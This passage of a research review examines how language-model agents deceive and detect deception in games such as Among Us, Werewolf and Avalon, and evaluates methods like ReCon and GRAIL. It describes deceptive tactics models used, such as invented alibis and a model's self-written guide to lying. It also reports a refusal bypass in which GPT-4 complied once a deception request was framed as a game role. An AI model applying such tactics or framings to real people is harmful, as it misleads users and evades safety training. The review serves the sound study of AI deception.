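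Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind. It is also unclear how much of the equivocation was deliberate. In a typical example, a player says they were near a room but "didn't really see what happened". A small model might say this to hide a murder or because it has lost track of where it was. The researchers conclude that the pattern reflects the model's training more than deliberate manipulation.

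### Are models harder to catch than people?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared language-model agents with people in Mafia, which has much the same rules as Werewolf. They ran 35 games in which ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, could speak whenever they chose, and used 28 earlier games between people recruited online as the comparison. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles removed, and guessed which two players were mafia. Kao and colleagues treated a wrong guess as a sign of good deception.

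| Transcript up to | Games (model / human) | At least one found, model games | At least one found, human games | Both found, model games | Both found, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 35 / 28 | 31.43% | 46.43% | 0% | 10.71% |
| Day 2 | 35 / 28 | 51.43% | 57.14% | 8.57% | 10.71% |
| Day 3 | 32 / 23 | 68.75% | 73.91% | 12.50% | 17.39% |
| Day 4 | 9 / 8 | 78% | 62.50% | 22% | 12.50% |
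| All transcripts | 111 / 87 | 52.27% | 58.62% | 8.09% | 12.64% |
| Random guessing | | 37.77% | 40.29% | 2.20% | 2.64% |

The mafia were harder to identify in the model games overall, but the evidence that models deceive better than people is weak. Even if all the transcripts were independent, a gap as large as that between 52 and 59 percent would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The transcripts aren't independent, because one game can supply four of them. On the fourth day, the mafia were harder to identify in the human games, although few games lasted that long.

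The two sets of games also differ in much more than who was lying. The average model game ran to roughly 29,500 words, and the average human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't confuse the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the long speeches hindered it. The innocent agents' behavior may also affect the results. The detector wrongly accused one of them, partly for suggesting that other players were steering the conversation. If innocent agents sound suspicious too, a guilty one can blend in without being especially good at deception.

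Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a set of statements from Werewolf that are labeled for truthfulness separately from the speaker's role. It includes 1,673 statements by players on the werewolf side in which a judge found nothing false, and the same number of false statements by villagers, all written on instruction. Good players in Avalon also have reasons to lie, so *Looking Into The Past* (2026) treats finding deceptive messages and finding evil players as separate tasks.

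### What newer models still get wrong

When newer models deceive, they state falsehoods more often than Llama 3.2 did. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, where agents can see, move around and talk. In 192 games with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6 27B, about 92 percent of the impostors' verbal deceptions were falsehoods and only about 1 percent were equivocation, almost exactly the reverse of the Llama result. They then ran a tournament of 1,152 games among 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. In the six models whose statements they analyzed, falsehoods made up 91 to 98 percent of verbal deception.

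Some of this reversal comes from how Ahn and colleagues define their categories. They count an impostor's accusation of someone else as a falsehood, and they define equivocation narrowly. But they also count invented alibis and fake eyewitness reports as falsehoods, and these together made up about a quarter of the falsehoods in the first 192 games. These are specific false claims, so the newer models did more than speak vaguely.

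As in the Llama games, talk was only modestly associated with winning. Impostors' victories were most closely associated with killing when nobody was watching and running away afterwards. It is hard to say how much of this is deception, since killing more people brings an impostor closer to winning however well they lie. Pretending to do tasks is more clearly deceptive, but the evidence linking it to winning was mixed. The three best impostor models did this 6.6 times as often as the three worst, but in the first 192 games it had no positive correlation with winning.

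Impostors also need enough information of their own to deceive players whose information is imperfect. When impostors could see only what was in front of them, they killed nobody in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave all the agents a full map with everyone's last known position.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis, measured beliefs directly. It covers more than 8,700 text games of Among Us with 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Before and after each discussion, every agent reported how strongly it suspected each of the others. An impostor's score for deception was the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion:

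score = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

When models played against copies of themselves, every model's score was negative, meaning that crewmates suspected the impostors more after the discussion than before it. Among the open models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving. In games between different models, crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detection (0.81), but impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their skill at deception (0.22). Impostors can also win in other ways, such as hiding until time runs out. Gao and colleagues similarly criticize win rates in Werewolf because they don't distinguish between weak inference, poor strategy and technical failures.

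The impostors can get a negative score even when they have deceived someone. Suppose a crewmate's suspicion rises from 25 to 40 percent because a witness speaks up, which gives a score of −15 points. If a confession would have raised suspicion to 100 percent, the impostor's denial kept it 60 points lower, and Sobel's definition would count that as deception. The score measures the effect of the whole discussion, so it can't show how suspicious the crewmates would have been if the impostor had said something else.

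Mirakhor found that impostors in the original version of the game, like Merlin, failed to hide what they knew: they confessed to kills, mentioned where they had killed someone, or said nothing when challenged. Mirakhor addressed this by having the game program prepare an alibi and a menu of three possible lies, and check each statement before the others heard it. With the checker on, 54.6 percent of the impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8 percent without it. Because the program helped with the deception, these games are weaker evidence of what the models would have invented alone.

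Honest agents also spread false information. Without the checker, 26.3 percent of crewmates' statements contained something made up, such as a visit to a room the speaker had never entered. Some crewmates repeated another player's accusation as something they had seen themselves. Percival's mistake about his own quests and Player 6's use of a secondhand accusation are similar errors.

The evidence on the other two failures is less clear. Larger models detect impostors better, which suggests that they would be harder to fool with the Assassin's argument about balance, but none of these studies tested such an argument. Agents still keep their plans out of what they say in public, as good players of these games must, so a supervisor still needs access to their private reasoning. Agents have become more patient. In Ellawela's 188 games, evil agents running on GPT-5.1 often let an early quest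 succeed to gain trust. All these models are older than the best available at the end of 2026, so some of the failures may now be rarer.

### Playing a liar on instruction

Nearly all of this evidence is open to the objection that deceiving well in a game may not indicate that a model would lie to a user. Wang and colleagues prompt Morgana to pretend to be Merlin and mislead the good side, so an agent that does this is following instructions. The players have also agreed to a game in which people lie, and we don't call someone dishonest for bluffing at poker. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue written by language models, points to role play as a general account of how such agents behave, and does not treat the measures it borrows from earlier work as validated tests of deception.

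Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 refused when they asked it to write a message to deceive others, but complied when they told it that it was Morgana in a game of Avalon and asked for a message to convince others that she was Merlin. They see this as a way around the model's safety training, which they think responds to the content of a request and not to its logic. But GPT-4 may have been right to treat the requests differently, because the first could have been for a scam and the second was for an ordinary move in a board game. To show that the game was a loophole, the researchers would have needed to test a harmful request presented as part of Avalon.

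The main reply to the objection is that a model's skill at deception matters even when the model is following instructions, because a scammer can write instructions too. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public platform where models compete at games, defends Werewolf on these grounds. The game lets researchers test how well a model manipulates others and resists manipulation, without real victims.

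Models can also work out for themselves how to deceive when instructed to. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5 mini reflected on its Werewolf games and wrote a guide for later ones. The guide said to "build a consistent persona before I start lying" and to make narrow claims that wouldn't invite an immediate check. This advice was meant for any game of this kind, and the model's results improved when it used it. The model had planned its lies in advance, but it had been told to win the game.

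Language models don't need detailed coaching to deceive in these games. In their first 192 games, Ahn and colleagues gave half of the impostor set-ups a prompt with deceptive tactics and worked examples, and the other half only the rules and the role. The impostors' win rates did not differ significantly. In the later tournament, every impostor had the shorter prompt, and falsehoods were still common. But an impostor's role gives it little choice about deceiving, so these results don't show what a model would do if honesty were a reasonable way to play. Ahn and colleagues therefore describe what they measured as deception within a game, not a general capacity to deceive.

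Evidence about a model's own disposition to deceive has to come from settings where it can choose whether to do so. In the game with a deadly room, the informed agent had no instruction to mislead the others, and models differed greatly in how often they did. Even there, a model may have misled the others because it recognized a contest and played to win. Avalon is much less informative about a model's disposition, because a model playing Morgana has to deceive to play well.

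## Which defence answers which source

If the three sources are different, a remedy for one should leave the others largely in place. Proof of a player's role removes uncertainty about that role but doesn't change what the player wants, and a fine for lying doesn't correct a player's miscount of the evil cards.

| Source | Matching remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect information | Claims that players can prove; a running estimate of each hidden role | The wish to mislead |
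| Conflicting interests | Payoffs that don't reward deceit; records that tie acts to players | Honest mistakes |
| False initial belief | Prompts to take another player's view and to revise earlier guesses | Secrets, and the motive to exploit them |

Proof can force players to reveal hidden information, although in Avalon it would also expose Merlin. Most research on language-model agents deals with the harder case, in which nobody can prove anything and players have to judge each other by what they say and do.

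### How ReCon works

Wang and colleagues' ReCon method extends step-by-step prompting, in which a model reasons before it answers. It splits each turn into several stages and keeps all but the last private. In the list below, H is the discussion so far, I is the private information that comes with the player's role, and G is the player's latest guess at everyone else's role.

1. **Guess.** From H, I and G, the model writes a new guess, G′, and marks its confidence in each role as "Certain" or "Unknown". G′ replaces G and carries over to the next turn.
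2. **Think.** From H, I and G′, it writes a private thought, T.
3. **Draft.** From T, G′, H and I, it drafts a statement, S.
4. **Imagine the listeners.** From S, H and I, it works out how each role, good or evil, would react to the draft, and whether the draft gives away its own role. Call this analysis O.
5. **Revise.** From T, S, H, O and I, it writes a new thought, T′, and a new statement, S′.
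6. **Speak.** The game program adds S′ to H, where the other players can read it.

In the paper's example, Merlin knows that Player 1 is evil but realizes that hinting at Player 1's role would expose his own. He therefore says only that Player 1 seems a bit suspicious after a failed quest.

ReCon's first stage deals with what the player can't see, and its fourth and fifth protect what the player wants to hide. It does less about false beliefs. The first-stage prompt tells the agent to consider its earlier guesses without relying solely on them, but each new guess starts from the last one, so a mistake could persist.

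### ReCon's results, and who benefits

Wang and colleagues ran their main test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now several generations old.

| Good side | Evil side | Games won by good |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Step-by-step prompting | 15.0% |
| ReCon | Step-by-step prompting | 83.3% |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% as printed, but probably 29.4% |

For the last row, the paper gives win rates of 19.4 percent for good and 70.6 percent for evil. Either good or evil wins each game, so these should add up to 100. The 2023 preprint by Wang and colleagues has the same mismatch. The evil figure fits 12 wins in 17 games, which would leave good with 29.4 percent. The result of a significance test for the evil side's improvement, given in an appendix, also roughly fits 12 wins in 17.

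The increase in win rate from 15.0 to 83.3 percent overstates what ReCon's extra stages contribute. ReCon used GPT-3.5 for the first thought and draft but GPT-4 for the revision, while the step-by-step agents used only GPT-3.5. When Wang and colleagues gave the step-by-step agents GPT-4, they won 40.0 percent of games, about half of ReCon's rate.

They also tested Claude 2 on the good side and removed parts of ReCon to see which ones mattered. These results come from about 40 games per version.

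| Version of the good side, on Claude 2 | Games won by good |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 45.0% |
| ReCon without guessing roles | 52.6% |
| ReCon without the private thinking stages | 57.9% |
| ReCon without imagining the listeners | 60.0% |
| ReCon without revision | 63.9% |
| Full ReCon | 73.7% |

Full ReCon did best, but the samples are too small to rank its parts.

ReCon also helped the deceivers a great deal. Against a good side that used ReCon, evil players won about 17 percent of games with step-by-step prompting and about 71 percent with ReCon. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse but argue that ReCon favors the good side, because good won more often when both sides had ReCon than when neither did. Even with the corrected figure, good's win rate rose from 15 to 29 percent, or roughly from 3 wins in 20 games to 5 in 17, and that difference could easily be chance.

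The evil side depended most on revision. Evil players still did significantly better than with step-by-step prompting when the researchers removed any other part, but not when they removed revision. This makes sense because asking how each listener will hear a statement is as useful for improving a lie as for protecting Merlin.

On BigToM, ReCon raised the average score of LLaMA-13b, a small open model, from .74 with step-by-step prompting to .84. The gain was about 14 points on forward belief but only 4 or 5 on backward belief, the harder task. Nearly all of the average gain came from the second half of the method, since the model averaged .73 after the first half. These scores are probably averages over single questions, not joint scores, because an even smaller model scored about .52 with plain prompting, close to what guessing would earn on single questions.

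Like other BigToM scores, these measure how well a model predicts someone else's mistake, not whether it would notice its own.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare statements by good players on six qualities, including logic and concealment, using more than 2,300 responses. GPT-4 preferred ReCon to step-by-step prompting on all six. To check its judgment, they asked 12 people to review 18 comparisons each, and the reviewers fully or mostly agreed with GPT-4 in 73 percent of cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the reviewers saw GPT-4's scores before giving their own opinion, and each of the 216 comparisons went to only one person, so the study can't show whether people agreed with one another. GPT-4 may also have favored its own writing, since it revised ReCon's statements.

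The same ratings suggest that using only half of ReCon can hurt secrecy. When agents thought privately but didn't revise, adding the role guess improved nearly every quality except concealment. An agent that has just written down everyone's likely role may have more to reveal by accident.

### Leaving the deduction to a probability model

Rahimirad and colleagues begin with a puzzle in which two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that also fails. Each pair must include one evil player, so Eve is good and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of being evil. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed to conclude that Eve is good.

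GRAIL, a 2025 program that plays Avalon, uses a factor graph for this kind of deduction. A factor graph is a mathematical model that connects unknown quantities through rules and probabilities. The program uses a language model for the conversation.

1. The graph has one unknown for each player, good or evil, and a rule that exactly two players are evil.
2. A small neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the teams, votes and quest results so far. It learned from the records of more than 100,000 online games, without their chat.
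3. The language model reads the conversation and judges whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns this into a prior of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. The value of β starts near zero and grows during the game, because early talk reveals little.
4. The program combines all this to find the most probable set of roles. It rates each player by comparing the best explanation in which that player is evil with the best one in which the player is good.
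5. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. The language model uses the ratings to write GRAIL's messages.

Suppose a player is 40 percent likely to be evil based on the game record alone, and the language model outputs "higher" when β is 0.1. This gives a prior of 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds that the player is evil rise from 2:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50 percent. The rule about two evil players then adjusts everyone's ratings together.

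Rahimirad and colleagues ran 20 games for each pairing of a good team and an evil team. They left out Merlin and the other special roles and used GPT-4.1 for both GRAIL and ReCon.

| Good team | Wins against random play | Wins against ReCon | Wins against DeepSeek-R1 | Wins against o4-mini | Average without random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 65% |
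| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 27% |

GRAIL's published average is 75 percent, but that includes games against evil players who acted at random. Without those games, the results for GRAIL and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 are too close to tell which is better. GRAIL has a clearer advantage in efficiency, because it produced less than a tenth as much text as any of the other agents.

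All four good teams did worst against evil players using ReCon. This result is a useful check on the earlier ones because different researchers obtained it with a newer model.

GRAIL's estimates also helped little unless its teammates acted on them. In games against ReCon and o4-mini, replacing one of the good side's four ReCon agents with GRAIL raised that side's average win rate from 20 to 23 percent. Replacing two raised it to 43 percent, and replacing three raised it to 65 percent. Rahimirad and colleagues say that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively.

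The researchers then tested GRAIL with people who didn't know that any of the players were programs. Three agents and one person played the good side against two people. Good won 67 percent of 15 games with GRAIL and 27 percent of 15 games with o4-mini. The difference is large, but with so few games it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL's estimates of human players' roles were less certain than its estimates of other agents' roles, and the conversation affected them more. The researchers take this as a sign that the people were better deceivers.

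GRAIL addresses imperfect information. It helps a deceiver less directly than ReCon does, because evil players already know who is evil. But an evil player could run it from a Servant's position to find out which vote would look most innocent.

It does not address conflicting interests, and its design could itself include a false initial belief. If a game had three evil players, the rule that there are exactly two would exclude the truth from the start, and no later evidence could correct the error. The neural network also learned how evil players behave from past games, so an opponent who plays differently could exploit it.

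### An estimate that agents seldom follow

A good estimate protects an agent only if it affects what the agent does. In a July 2026 audit, Gao and colleagues tested this with nine-player Werewolf games between agents running on a DeepSeek model. Three players were wolves. A program kept each agent's estimates of the others' roles and updated them after events such as accusations and votes:

logit(new) = logit(old) + w × d × c

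Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The weight w depends on the type of event, d is the direction in which the event points, and c is the credibility of its source. For example, a villager who knows nothing would give each of the other eight players a 37.5 percent chance of being a wolf. If w and d are both 1, an accusation from a fully credible player (c = 1) raises this to 62 percent, and one from a half-credible player (c = 0.5) raises it to 50 percent.

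The researchers varied which agents could see their estimates.

| Who saw the estimates | Games | Games won by the good side |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| Wolves only | 150 | 31.3% |

The rise from 20.5 to 39.0 percent is very unlikely to be chance, but the other two rows make it hard to explain. The good side won more often when only the wolves had estimates than when nobody did. If the estimates simply helped whoever could see them, the good side should have done worse in the wolves-only games and best when only its own members had estimates. The gap between the last two rows could be chance.

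The control games may be part of the problem. Their prompts kept the structure built around beliefs but left out the beliefs, which may have made them worse than prompts that never mentioned beliefs. Gao and colleagues treat the cause as unresolved.

The estimates did coincide with fewer mistakes by the witch, a good player who can poison someone once. Without estimates, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a good player in 22 of them. With estimates, they used it in 11 games and poisoned a good player in 4. They killed seven wolves in both cases.

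Agents chose the program's top suspect only about a fifth of the time. Telling them to follow the program more strictly raised agreement only from 25 to 28 percent, in 80 games per version. The good side's win rate fell from 41.2 to 36.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Following the estimates more closely might not have helped. When only the good side had them, the top suspect was a wolf 49 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37.5 percent for a random guess. An agent that follows such weak evidence without question could accuse an innocent player too confidently.

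### Learning to read the conversation

For AVCORP, the collection of annotated Avalon games, Saad and colleagues (November 2026) asked how much the conversation adds to the record of quests. Each of the 250 games has three good players and two evil ones. One good player, the Investigator, must name the evil pair from the other four players. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right 16.7 percent of the time.

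Quest results alone identify the evil pair in only 12 games. For instance, if the Investigator goes on a two-player quest that fails, the other member must be evil, but any of the remaining three players could be the partner. GPT-5.4 also read the conversation and wrote out the Investigator's reasoning, including what each suspect might want others to believe. The final collection of this reasoning identifies the right pair in 233 games (93.2 percent).

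This shows that the games contain plenty of evidence beyond the quest results, but the comparison exaggerates the role of talk. The 12 are games in which the quest results leave only one possible pair, while the 233 are correct judgments, which don't require certainty. A probability model could often make a good guess from quest results that still allow several pairs. GPT-5.4 also saw who had led each round and how everyone had voted. In Rahimirad and colleagues' tests, a version of GRAIL that ignored the conversation when judging players still won about 75 percent of its games.

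The selection method is another reason for caution. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of the reasoning for each round, one of them using ReCon, and a judge model picked the better version. When both versions met all its criteria, as happened with 79 percent of the pairs, the judge chose the one closer to the true roles. But the effect may have been small. Two people who didn't know the roles reviewed 79 of these choices, and one agreed with the judge on 77 of them and the other on 78.

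The dialogue is also almost entirely machine-written. For most of the games, a program assigned each speaker a tactic, and a language model wrote a statement to match. Skilled good speakers used only cooperative tactics, such as sharing evidence, while skilled evil speakers used only opportunistic or hostile ones, such as misleading emphasis. In real games, both honest and dishonest players can share evidence or quote it selectively, so the assigned tactics may have made the evil players easier to recognize.

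Saad and colleagues used 225 of the games to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the collected reasoning, then trained it further with rewards for naming the right players, among other things. They tested it on the other 25 games.

| Detector | Held-out games with the evil pair correctly named |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 |
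| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12 of 25, depending on the prompt |

A small model can learn to match a much larger one on this task. The ranking of the leading models is less certain, because two games separate first place from third and the researchers trained the best version only once.

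The detector did less well on 20 games between people, which had six players, the usual special roles and ten possible pairs. The best version from the first test named the right pair in 7 games. Without training, the same model got 4 right with the same prompt and 8 with a simpler one. Training did improve a score, measured over all rounds, that combines how many evil players the model finds with how many of its accusations are correct, mainly because the model found more of the evil players. Some of the benefit of training therefore carried over to human conversation, but not enough to make the final verdicts reliably better.

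Saad and colleagues argue that releasing the collection gives deceivers no new ability, because the tactics come from published theories and the only reasoning included is the Investigator's. They accept that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive statements. An evil player could also use the detector to choose the least suspicious of several drafts. ReCon already prompts a model to imagine its listeners, and the model could use a detector as a practice listener.

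Like GRAIL, the detector addresses imperfect information but doesn't change the players' motives. Its training could also give it a false initial belief about how liars talk, especially if it was trained on machine-written dialogue and is then used on people.

### Making deceit less worthwhile

None of these programs gives an evil player a reason to be honest. A direct remedy for conflicting interests would change what the player gains by lying. In the earlier example of a Servant with an unknown adviser, an enemy wins 3 points in the second round if the Servant believes a lie and loses 3 if the Servant acts on the truth, so a believed lie leaves the enemy 6 points better off than the truth. To deter lying, a penalty multiplied by the chance of catching the liar must be more than 6. If the Servant catches half of all lies, the penalty must be more than 12 points.

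Such a fine depends on knowing who lied, which Avalon hides. A penalty for a failed quest would have to fall on the whole team, including its innocent members. A detector could pick out suspects, but the best AVCORP detector got seven held-out games wrong, and in each it missed an evil player, accused a good one, or both.

Suppose instead that players had to sign their quest cards. Each evil player could sabotage only one quest before being exposed, and the four good players could then vote down any team that included them. At most two quests would fail, but evil needs three. Good would not need Merlin's hints, so it would win three games in four, the same as if players could prove which side they were on. The evil players would still want quests to fail, but they could no longer achieve this by lying about their loyalty.

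Signed cards hold players accountable by revealing who did what, so they address imperfect information as well as conflicting interests, and sources and defences match less neatly here than the table suggests. Removing the Assassin's guess would better isolate the effect of changing payoffs, because Merlin could be honest with his own side while every role stayed secret.

Accountability can also help a deceiver, because it is easy to build a good record while little is at stake, as the enemy adviser did.

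It is also unclear how well changing payoffs would work on language models, since tenfold rewards barely changed the behaviour of most of the open models that could choose whether to defect. If an agent's prompt tells it to deceive, changing the prompt could reduce deception more than changing the payoffs.
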